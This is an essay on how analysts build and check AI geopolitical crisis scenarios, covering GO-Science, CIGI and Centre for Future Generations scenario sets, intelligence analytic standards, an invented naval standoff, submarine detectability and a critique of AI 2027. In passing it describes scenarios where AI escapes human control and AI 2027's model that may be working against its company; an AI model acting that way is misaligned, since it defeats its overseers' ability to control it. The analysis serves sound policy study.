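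A scenario needs a date, because a premise that is reasonable for 2035 may be far-fetched for 2028. Cass-Beggs and da Mota set theirs in 2030. They note that moving the date to 2027 or 2035 would change how likely each level of AI capability was, but not the levels themselves.

The choice of actors can change how a scenario unfolds. One of the CIGI scenarios, Hypercompetition, has several superintelligent AI systems that people can control. In one version five companies own them, and in the other the American and Chinese governments do. The company heads care less about national power than political leaders would, and their governments may be working for them. A crisis policy designed for two governments with a hotline might be useless in the version with five companies.

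### Choosing the uncertainties

A critical uncertainty is a factor that strongly affects the outcome and could plausibly turn out in different ways. To choose critical uncertainties, participants using the worksheet for GO-Science's *Scenarios* tool list at least ten, describe each as a range between two opposite outcomes, and vote for the most important and uncertain. The two with the most votes form the axes of a grid with four scenarios.

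Two axes are too few for a subject like AI, so *AI Scenarios 2030* has six:

- **Capability:** how far AI improves, and at which tasks it matches or exceeds people.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can use their systems.
- **Security:** whether AI stays under human control, and how well malicious people can exploit it.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it.
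- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mostly replaces workers or assists them.
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on standards, or rivalry drives them towards conflict.

GO-Science scores each factor from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are the plausible extremes for 2030. A capability score of 1 therefore still means AI well ahead of what existed when the scenarios were published. The scenarios use three capability scores. At 1, progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. At 3, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. At 5, progress accelerates and AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

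| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The setting for a crisis differs greatly between the scenarios. In Slow Burn, states launch frequent cyberattacks, but good defences keep tensions from rising much. In Open Frontier, AI-generated content has caused several international incidents, and conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips. In Augmented Growth, allies share safety standards but suspect some countries of cheating. Transformation Economy includes little about war, but Britain depends heavily on American AI. In Take-Off, an arms race is as tense as the Cold War, and automated decisions could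 cause a fatal miscalculation.

An analyst of crises would have to split up the cooperation score because it combines agreements on AI, military rivalry and the state of supply chains, which can change independently. For example, two countries could sign a safety agreement and confront each other at sea in the same month. GO-Science dealt with a similar problem when it updated the set. The 2023 version had treated labour displacement as part of adoption, and GO-Science separated them because how widely people use AI is distinct from how it affects jobs.

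The Centre for Future Generations narrowed 25 factors to nine by asking whether a change in each would alter major decisions and whether each was reasonably independent of the others. It dropped the question of whether AI can undermine nuclear deterrence because it judged that superintelligence would probably do so. James Fearon argues that a disarming strike is unlikely to succeed even with AGI, which is a reason to doubt that judgment. A scenario about nuclear crises should therefore treat whether deterrence survives as a separate uncertainty.

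### Combining them and removing the contradictions

The number of possible futures grows quickly as uncertainties are added. In 2023, GO-Science started with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It tested the outcomes against one another and discarded the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 set, GO-Science rewrote every scenario but kept many of the earlier themes, and it does not report a new count of combinations.

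The CIGI workshop combined five rates of AI progress, controllable or uncontrollable systems, and one, two or many leading developers, which gave 30 possible combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five scenarios from these, favouring extreme ones because they are harder to handle and governments tend to neglect them.

The Centre for Future Generations uses nine yes-or-no factors, which give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Instead of reviewing each one, its researchers looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were incompatible. This is efficient, but wrongly ruling out a single pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total.

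One of their rules excludes an AI arms race between the United States and China unless AI has automated much of AI research. They reason that governments would not treat AI as a security priority without the explosive progress that such automation could bring. But governments can race because they expect that progress, or because they wrongly believe a rival has achieved it, as Americans once believed in a missile gap. The rule therefore excludes some of the most useful scenarios for studying crises.

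Another rule depends on a term that the researchers define in two ways. Their list of factors defines a "narrow" American lead as less than a year ahead of China, but the rule defines it as at least a year. The rule excludes any future that has both a narrow lead and a single developer a year ahead of all its competitors, unless there is an international agreement on AI. This makes sense for American front-runners under the first definition, because an American developer cannot be a year ahead of everyone if the United States is less than a year ahead of China. Under the second definition, the rule excludes a coherent future in which one American company is far ahead. That future matters to anyone who worries that a state might attack to preserve a monopoly.

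### Writing the sequence of events

A combination of answers only describes conditions. To turn it into a scenario, the writer has to explain who does what, in what order and why. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios year by year, and some share an opening and then split at an event, so a reader can see which event made the difference. Yearly steps are too long for a crisis, though. Kennedy and Khrushchev reached their deal over Cuba within 12 days, so a crisis scenario needs to go day by day, and sometimes hour by hour.

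The writer also has to keep track of what each side knows at each point. A government that learns on Friday that a cyberattack was an accident cannot take that into account the Wednesday before. In Hypercompetition, Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that nobody was confident enough of its own lead, or of surviving a counterattack, to attack a rival before the rival finished its superintelligence. Readers can dispute that reason, which they could not do if the scenario had left out the possibility of attack.

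### Having outsiders challenge it

Outside criticism can change how a scenario ends. The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that a government-backed arms race would lead to acute conflict. Later feedback suggested that countries might instead choose measured, strategic actions and settle into a lasting division of the world. The researchers found this plausible enough to write both endings. Keeping only the original ending would have assumed an answer to how states behave in a crisis, which is the question people studying crises want to investigate.

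The critics need to be independent of the writers. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's rules for British officials on checking the quality of analysis, requires whoever checks a piece of work to be independent of whoever did it. How independent they must be depends on the work's importance and complexity. Independence from industry is harder to judge. The Centre for Future Generations excluded experts with direct ties to AI companies, while GO-Science's outside advisers included people from Google DeepMind and IBM. Company researchers may know more about what AI will soon be able to do, but they also have reasons to exaggerate it.

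Projects that consult the same people are less independent than they look. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs advised both GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre also consulted Cass-Beggs and da Mota. If all three sets of scenarios include a dangerous arms race, that is weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached the idea independently.

A crisis scenario also needs critics who understand the other side. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, for contributing several experts. But it names only 18 of the 20 people it says it consulted, and none of those named is listed under Concordia. Readers therefore cannot tell who gave a Chinese view of the arms race, or what they thought of it.

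### What the standards demand

A writer can follow all seven steps and still produce a poor scenario. Five standards help to judge the result. The breaches in the table are invented examples.

| Standard | What it demands | What a breach looks like on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A reader can see the sources, the assumptions, who chose them and what the writers left out | "Experts agree that war would follow", with no names and no mention of other endings |
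| No unfounded assumptions | Each premise has evidence, a stated argument or a label saying that it is a supposition | "By 2029 AI has disabled every early-warning system", followed at once by what the generals do next |
| Internal consistency | Statements do not contradict one another, and terms keep their meaning | All satellites fail on Monday, and on Tuesday the president studies new satellite pictures |
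| Incentives | Each actor has a reason for what it does, given its aims and what it knows | A cautious government attacks overnight because the plot needs a war |
| Spread of outcomes | The scenarios end in different ways, including some in which AI helps | Four scenarios end in four kinds of war |

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, has official rules that cover much of this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must describe how good their sources are and keep information separate from assumptions and judgements. The directive defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts should state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the evidence. They should also explain what would follow if it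 were wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgement.

Parts of *AI Scenarios 2030* would not meet that rule. In its Take-Off scenario, states behave recklessly because even a small lead in AI could leave an adversary "blind and defenceless through cyberwarfare". They would have much less reason to behave this way if that premise were false. But GO-Science's evidence on global conflict supports only a weaker claim, that an AI-based weapon could possibly disrupt the military balance. That evidence does not cover how a state might protect itself, for instance by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. The premise may still be worth exploring, but it should be labelled as an open assumption.

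ODNI also requires analysis to be internally consistent. A key GO-Science finding is that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated", but in its Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The two are consistent if Open Frontier is the less likely future, but GO-Science says that estimating the likelihood of its scenarios is outside its scope. "Expected" is still a forecast, and GO-Science gives neither a number for it nor a reason to prefer one scenario to another.

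ODNI wants analysts who change their minds to explain what new information or reasoning led them to do so. GO-Science does this in an annex. For example, it lowered Open Frontier's capability score from 3 to 1 to make clear that this future involves a slowdown. It cut Take-Off's security score from 4 to 1 because it had merged an older scenario, about AI that escapes control, into Take-Off. It replaced that older scenario with Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities. The annex lists Slow Burn's new access score as 2, while the scenario itself gives 3. Readers can find this small mistake only because GO-Science published both the scores and the changes.

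The demand for a spread of outcomes matches ODNI's rule that analysts assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event could have serious results. But five scenarios can easily meet that demand while differing in ways irrelevant to the decision. In GO-Science's set, the only scenario with the most capable AI, Take-Off, also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. If a crisis policy fails in Take-Off, an official cannot tell whether the cause was very capable AI, uncontrolled AI or hostile relations. GO-Science notes that more capable AI could encourage countries to cooperate, so a defence ministry could add a sixth scenario in which it does and see whether the policy still fails.

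When choosing its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations deliberately left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It did this because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered these futures unlikely. Because it explains this, readers know not to count its scenarios as evidence that open models usually lead to disaster.

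The standard about incentives follows from the bargaining model. If a scenario ends in war, its writer should be able to name what kept the two sides from a deal. "Tensions rose until war broke out" doesn't explain why they failed to reach one.

### Words for likelihood

When a scenario's writers estimate how likely something is, they need words that all readers will understand the same way. ODNI gives analysts seven pairs of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities.

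| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The terms prevent gross misunderstandings, but they are too broad to show small changes. If AI raised the chance of war in a crisis from 10% to 11.5%, war would still be "very unlikely". An analyst who wants to report such a change has to give the numbers.

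Confidence describes how well a judgement is supported, including the quality of its sources and logic, while likelihood describes how probable an event is. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, and have little confidence in a report that an attack is almost certain. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, senior readers were confused when reports did so. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that the evidence is poor or that the analyst doubts there will be an attack. A clear version would be "An attack is likely. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on one source."

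Neither GO-Science nor the Centre for Future Generations gives likelihoods for its scenarios. This is reasonable when the purpose is to test plans, because governments can plan without likelihoods. But it leaves readers no basis for treating five scenarios as equally likely, or for estimating the danger by counting how many end badly.

### A naval standoff

In an invented scenario set in March 2028, state A's defence ministry has a new AI tool that drafts plans for missile strikes. The ministry has to decide whether A's fleet may use the tool during a standoff with state B over a disputed reef. The actors are A's president and fleet commander and B's prime minister and naval staff.

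The analyst chooses three uncertainties: whether the aid really cuts the time A needs to plan a strike from two days to six hours, whether B knows that A has the aid, and whether B believes that the aid leaves it only hours of warning. Each has a yes-or-no answer, which gives eight combinations. Two are contradictory because B cannot believe that the aid shortens its warning without knowing that A has it. The analyst keeps the combination in which the aid saves no time but B believes it does, because that is not contradictory.

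To get a spread of outcomes from the remaining six, the analyst writes up three. In one, B never hears of the aid, which works well and shows A's commander that a strike would fail, so A negotiates. In another, the aid saves no time but B is alarmed anyway. In the third, the aid works and B is alarmed, with these events:

- **Day 1:** Ships from both navies block each other near the reef.
- **Day 3:** A newspaper reports that A's fleet can now plan a strike in six hours.
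- **Day 4:** B's naval staff, who had counted on two days' warning, tell the prime minister that A could destroy B's coastal missiles before their crews were ready.
- **Day 5:** B puts the crews on alert. The prime minister does not want a war over a reef, but fears losing the missiles and can cancel the alert at any time.
- **Day 6:** A's officials learn of the alert and conclude that B is preparing to attack.
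- **Day 7:** A's commander gives the president a strike plan drafted with the aid. The president has to choose between using it and calling B's prime minister.

An assumption register lists the premises on which the sequence depends.

| Premise | Support | Confidence | Effect if false | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aid cuts A's planning time to six hours | A's own trials, without an opponent who adapts | Moderate | Little changes, as long as B believes it | In exercises, staff with the aid take as long as staff without it |
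| B learns about the aid | Argument: armed forces often publicise new technology | Moderate | B keeps its usual readiness, and the sequence stops on day 3 | B's officials and naval journals never mention the aid |
| B believes it has only hours of warning | Comparison with the imaginary missile gap, and no direct evidence | Low | B has no reason for an alert | B's exercises still assume two days' warning |
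| B responds by putting its crews on alert | Argument: an alert is quick and reversible, while withdrawing the ships would be humiliating | Moderate | B calls A or waits, which leaves time for talks | In a game, former officials from B choose to call A first |
| A's officials conclude that B is preparing to attack | None: this is a supposition | Low | A waits, and B can stand its crews down | In an exercise, officials who see the same alert judge it defensive |

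The confidence column rates the support for each premise, not its probability. Suppose the analyst thinks each of the last four premises has a 70% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, which is "likely" in ODNI's terms. The chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the whole sequence leading up to the president's decision is "unlikely".

A's navy would probably focus on testing whether the aid saves time, because that premise is the easiest to test. The register shows that this premise matters least to the danger. B's belief about its warning time matters much more and has weaker support. The ministry should therefore find out what B's naval staff think the aid can do before deciding whether the fleet may use it. The ministry might also tell B about the aid's limits, though this would confirm that the aid exists, and B might not believe the stated limits.

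The Government Analysis Function asks for a similar record, which it calls an assumptions log. For each assumption, officials should quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. These details help when the facts change. If B held an exercise in 2027 that assumed two days' warning, A's ministry would know which premise to revise and whom to ask about it.

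### Exploring an unlikely premise

One fair objection to strict standards is that they could make scenarios too cautious. Evidence is usually weakest for events that have never happened, and some of those would matter most. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set aside which events are most likely and consider "What if they occurred?" They argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to prepare, because the consequences could be so large.

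This is a good argument for writing the scenario, as long as its writers label the unlikely premise as unlikely. Suppose the premise has a 5% chance of being true and, if true, a 40% chance of leading to war. The probability of war by this route is then 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, but a reader who misses the label may think it is 40%. The label also stops the writers from treating the premise as established in their later work.

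Cass-Beggs and da Mota mostly follow this rule. They describe human control of superintelligence as highly unlikely, at least if superintelligence arrives soon. They include this scenario because some companies and policymakers are relying on it, and because human control could lead to war or tyranny even if it were possible. They also call a complete stall in AI progress unlikely and use it as the lower limit of what could happen.

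They are less careful with a premise that matters more in a crisis. In both scenarios with controllable superintelligence, whoever controls it has "effective omnipotence" over anyone who does not. They list this as an assumption but do not argue for it or say how likely it is. If a country without superintelligence could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, its rival would not be omnipotent, and both would have reasons to bargain.

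Labels can also get lost when people summarise. The CIGI report's executive summary calls the stall unlikely, but when it introduces the scenarios with controllable superintelligence, it omits the warning that appears later. An official who read only the summary would not know that the writers doubted the premise. Putting the warning in the scenario's title or first sentence would make it harder to lose.

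## Checking a published scenario

Checking a published scenario should begin with what its writers said it was for, because that often gets lost in summaries. The submarine scenario from Pruet and colleagues, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, is an illustration, not a forecast. In the scenario, capabilities that planners did not expect until much later exist by 2040. Pruet and colleagues never say that submarines will become easy to find or that anyone will attack them, so a reader who concludes that missile submarines will be vulnerable by 2040 has added several premises.

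| Premise | Support in the paper | Effect if false |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes sensing research ten times faster from 2030 | None for the number, which is an illustration | The advances come later |
| There is a century's worth of progress left to make | None | Research reaches a physical limit and stops |
| Some sensor can detect a quiet submarine from far away | Work on magnetic sensors, and early signs that AI can help discover better superconductors for them | Submarines stay hidden |
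| A rival builds enough sensors and links them to weapons | None | The discovery stays in the laboratory |
| Methods of hiding do not keep up | None | Neither side gains a lasting advantage |
| A leader is tempted to strike, or fears that a rival will | A general argument that sudden advantages make attack more attractive | Crises go on much as before |

The gaps in the middle column are not a fault in an illustration, but they would be in a forecast.

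### A century of research in ten years

Ten years of research at ten times the usual pace gives 100 years of progress, provided that AI speeds up all of the work. Some of it, such as sea trials and manufacture, may take as long as ever. If 20% of the work cannot go faster and the other 80% goes ten times faster, the overall gain is

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 3.6 times.

If 20% of the work cannot go faster and AI does the rest ten times faster, the overall gain is 3.6 times, so ten years give 36 years of progress. If half the work cannot go faster, the gain is 1.8 times, or 18 years. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, and it implies that the slow part of the work soon matters more than the speed of the AI. With 20% of the work fixed, AI that was a hundred times faster instead of ten would raise the overall gain only from 3.6 to 4.8 times.

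Pruet and colleagues compare the pace of research with the life of the Columbia class, the next American missile submarines. They write that before the last of the twelve submarines first deploys, science will be fifty years beyond the state once expected for the year that submarine retires. If it first deploys in about 2040, when science would have reached the state once expected for 2130, their claim implies that it retires in about 2080. The table shows when, at each pace, sensing science would reach the state once expected for 2080.

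| Share of the work that AI cannot speed up | Overall pace | Progress from 2030 to 2040 | Reaches the state once expected for 2080 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 100 years | 2035 |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 36 years | 2044 |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 18 years | 2057 |

Even in the slowest case, science overtakes the submarine more than 20 years before the submarine retires. The scenario therefore supports Pruet and colleagues' point that navies base their plans on historical rates of progress and may be wrong to do so, but it doesn't support any particular date.

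The formula holds only if the slow and fast parts of the work happen one after the other and their shares stay fixed. AI might replace some sea trials with simulations, which would shrink the slow part. Physical limits could instead reduce the gain from faster research. If ordinary research would have run out of improvements after 15 years, research at ten times the pace would run out after 18 months.

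The factor of ten is disputed. Microsoft's chief executive has set a goal of fitting the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, a tenfold speedup. But the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan, whom Pruet and colleagues also quote, warn that AI could slow science down, because people may keep using a wrong theory for longer if it gives good predictions. Pruet and colleagues think the case for a large acceleration is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of it.

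### From finding submarines to destroying them

Suppose that five missile submarines are at sea and an attacker has a 0.9 chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one survives to retaliate. If the attacker also has only a 0.9 chance of destroying each submarine it finds, the chance of destroying all five falls to 0.35. The attacker would also have to destroy any missiles and bombers on land at about the same time, which is one reason Fearon doubts that a disarming strike could work.

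The assumption to question is that each submarine is detected independently. Submarines of the same class have similar hulls and machinery, so a sensor that detects one may detect them all. In the extreme case, there is a 90% chance that the sensor works against the whole class and a 10% chance that it works against none of them. The attacker still finds 4.5 submarines on average, but the chance of finding all five rises from 59% to 90%. Sending ten submarines to sea would reduce the chance of finding all of them to 35% if the detections were independent, but it would stay at 90% if the submarines shared a weakness. A state in that position would do better to add a different kind of weapon, such as mobile missiles on land. Britain usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, so it gets little protection from numbers in either case.

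If countermeasures such as decoys, quieter machinery or new patrol areas cut the chance of finding each submarine from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance of finding all five drops to 17%, assuming each detection is independent. At 0.5, it is 3%. In the scenario, AI speeds up only research on finding submarines, although it would probably help to hide them too. Pruet and colleagues' own list of possible breakthroughs includes coatings that make ships and aircraft harder to detect. But the hiding side has a disadvantage, because a navy can update a sensor network's software in weeks, while a hull built in the 2030s has to last for decades.

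An attacker who understood these odds would have good reason to hold back. The danger may come sooner from the state that owns the submarines. If its leaders think they are about to lose their second-strike force, they may put other missiles on alert or let junior officers launch them, even if the rival's strike would fail. They might also struggle to learn whether their fear was justified. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make major discoveries inside a data centre while showing almost no sign of them outside. Such secrecy has a precedent. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, and hid it for years before academics published the idea.

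The share of work that AI cannot speed up affects the incentive to attack as well as the date of a breakthrough, because a gradual shift in power gives less reason to attack than a sudden one. A navy that expects sensing to reach the state projected for 2080 in 2057 can redesign its submarines, but one that expects this in 2035 may feel it has to do something drastic.

### The confrontation in AI 2027

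The submarine scenario takes up one paragraph and leaves most of its steps to the reader. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave much more detail in *AI 2027*, a story that soon moves month by month, with figures for computing power, revenue and public opinion. They called it their best guess and said their goal was predictive accuracy. It is therefore a forecast as well as a scenario, so readers can compare its predictions with events as well as check its logic.

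The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up AI research, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. The confrontation between their governments develops in four stages:

- **Mid-2026:** China's leaders begin to nationalise AI research and gather computing power at Tianwan, the site of a nuclear power plant. Some discuss blockading or invading Taiwan.
- **February 2027:** China steals OpenBrain's best model. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.
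- **August 2027:** The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, and Chinese offers of arms control lead nowhere.
- **October 2027:** OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. A committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to stop using it while DeepCent is two months behind.

The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

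Kokotajlo and colleagues disclosed much of their method. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and published separate papers on their forecasts. In notes inside the story, they warn that the story is much less certain after 2026, and that AI might improve up to about five times faster or slower in 2027 than they describe. They wrote the race ending first, because they found it most plausible, and then a more hopeful one from the same starting point.

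### What happens next?

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, later published *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), which proposes that anyone recommending a policy write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. Writing the story can expose six faults: empty appeals to good values, bad analogies, consequences nobody has thought through, optimistic assumptions about incentives, inconsistencies, and failure to address the main problem. These tests are meant for policies, but they also work on the confrontation in *AI 2027*.

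The story is mostly specific, but it is vague about diplomacy. China's offers "lead nowhere", but readers never learn what China offered, so they cannot judge whether a deal was possible. They do learn that the offers fail because American officials prefer to extend their lead and nobody knows how to monitor an agreement.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, argues that superintelligence would be a decisive advantage in the same sense as nuclear weapons, so whoever was about to get it second would have a strong incentive to "flip the gameboard". He attributes America's early nuclear restraint to Americans not being "psychos", but American officials also doubted that their few bombs would defeat the Soviet Union. If a lead in AI is similarly hard to turn into victory, the country behind has less reason to panic.

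Readers can test whether a scenario follows through on its events by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The movement of forces around Taiwan does badly on this test. Taiwan makes more than 80% of the chips for American AI, so a standoff there should frighten investors and disrupt supplies. Yet six months later in the story, the American stock market is in a historic boom, and there has been no further mention of the forces.

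To find ignored incentives, the AI Futures Project asks whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. The theft passes this test. China's spies expect only one chance, so its leaders weigh stealing a weaker model now against waiting for a better one that may be harder to steal. The scenario's account of August 2027 is less convincing. China's leaders believe that a small gap in AI means a critical gap in military power, and that the gap will probably grow. That is close to the situation in which Burdette and Demelash think preventive attack is most likely, but China does not attack and the main text does not explain why. Possible reasons include American nuclear weapons and China's own use of smuggled Taiwanese chips. Without knowing which reason applies, a reader cannot tell what would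 lead China to attack.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that the test fails for leaders such as Donald Trump, who in that reader's view often act from ego or whim. The post partly anticipates this objection by accepting that people may fail to pursue their interests, but it asks the writer to explain why.

In August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and working more slowly, and the story predicts that the gap will probably grow. In October, DeepCent is "still just two months behind". These statements seem inconsistent, but they can both be true because a gap in time differs from a gap in ability. In June, OpenBrain's research on algorithms runs at ten times the normal pace, so a two-month lead equals 20 months of normal research. By September, the pace is 50 times normal, and the same lead equals 100 months. The American lead has therefore grown fivefold when measured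 in normal research, although OpenBrain still cannot pause for more than two months without risking it. Whether Chinese leaders feel close behind or hopelessly outmatched depends on which measure they use, and this could decide whether they wait or attack.

The last test is whether the story leaves out anything essential, and for a study of crises it omits two things. The Pentagon's target would probably be Tianwan, which holds more than half of DeepCent's computing power. The story calls Tianwan's power station the largest nuclear plant in the world but never mentions that an attack could release radioactive material, a danger that worried Begin's government at Osirak. It also doesn't explain how Washington expects to bomb a nuclear-armed state without provoking retaliation, although officials in the story do wonder whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence.

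### How the predictions have fared

Kokotajlo and colleagues have graded their own predictions twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) put the figure at roughly 70–90%.

| Prediction | Result, as the authors judged it |
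|---|---|
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| AI scores 85% on a software engineering test by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |
| AI transforms coding in early 2026 | "Very on-point" |
| The best Chinese models are six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on one index, which may understate the gap |
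| The leading company can keep out major cybercrime groups by mid-2026 | Probably not |
| China's leaders nationalise AI research from mid-2026 | No sign of it |

People who grade their own predictions may be too generous, especially when the predictions are loosely worded. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, was more favourable than the self-grading and found that events in autumn 2025 were only about a month behind the scenario. But it covered the predictions that were easiest to verify.

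The forecasts behind the story moved later during 2025, then earlier in the first quarter of 2026. The authors explained in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, not the middle of their range. They also corrected a graph that had shown the wrong curve. When the story came out, Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

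The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect that an AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November.

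This does not contradict the August figure of 70–90%, which combines several measures, including revenue and computing power, while the November figure is for a single measure at one company. METR's estimate is also uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report.

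Critics disagree about what the new evidence means. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because it has not published comparable records. The November revision relies heavily on Anthropic, so the two describe different companies and use different measures. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *My AI Predictions for 2027* firmly predicts that AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way by the end of that year. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that many other forecasters have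 been too cautious about AI.

The last entry in the table matters most for a study of crises. The story did fairly well on technology, but Chinese nationalisation, the first step of its confrontation, had not happened by August 2026. That step matters because it concentrates the computing power, prompts the theft and protects DeepCent from sabotage. Accurate predictions about coding are weak evidence that the authors understand how the Chinese government will behave. They may also have misjudged the US government. In the story, the Pentagon begins quietly expanding its use of OpenBrain in late 2026, but the real Pentagon was openly using AI in a war by spring 2026.

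Kokotajlo's previous scenario, written in 2021, has a mixed record on politics. It correctly predicted American limits on chip exports to China, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that these came in late 2022, when the scenario had expected them in mid-2024, and that a predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen.

### Why a detailed story is persuasive

A scenario quickly becomes less likely as details are added. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that China centralises its AI research. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it steals a leading American model. If it steals one, there is a 60% chance that the United States retaliates with a cyberattack. If the United States does so, there is a 50% chance that both sides move forces towards Taiwan. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6%.

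The sequence will feel more likely than that to many readers, because each event supplies a reason for the next. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this effect with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the following year, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations was. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any future with both events also includes the suspension.

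The AI Futures Project acknowledges a related problem called the simulation heuristic, in which people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily imagine it. It warns that writing a detailed scenario can make its authors overconfident, and that phrases like "with 38% probability" are awkward to include in a story. Its main remedies are to write several scenarios with different starting points and to choose policies that would work in many of them.

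A detailed story can still be a good reason to raise an estimate. Someone who had never considered that a stolen model could lead to a standoff over Taiwan has learned of another way a war could start, and should think a war of some kind slightly more likely. The mistake is to conclude that the particular story is likely. An analyst can guard against this by estimating the chance of the broad event, such as any military clash over AI, before reading the scenario, and then writing an equally detailed story in which the same crisis ends peacefully. An analyst also shouldn't dismiss the danger if China never nationalises its AI companies, because the two countries could still end up in a confrontation some other way.

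## Planning for AI capabilities that scenarios cannot describe well

*AI 2027* could give figures for computing power and revenue because both had followed trends for years. Scenario writers have much less evidence about other features of AI, such as inventions nobody has made yet and abilities that companies keep secret. They usually guess at these or leave them out, but an analyst can often set limits on an unknown, work out what it would change, or choose measures that don't depend on it.

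### Pace

Forecasters have recently misjudged how fast AI improves. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

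Todd expected faster AI progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

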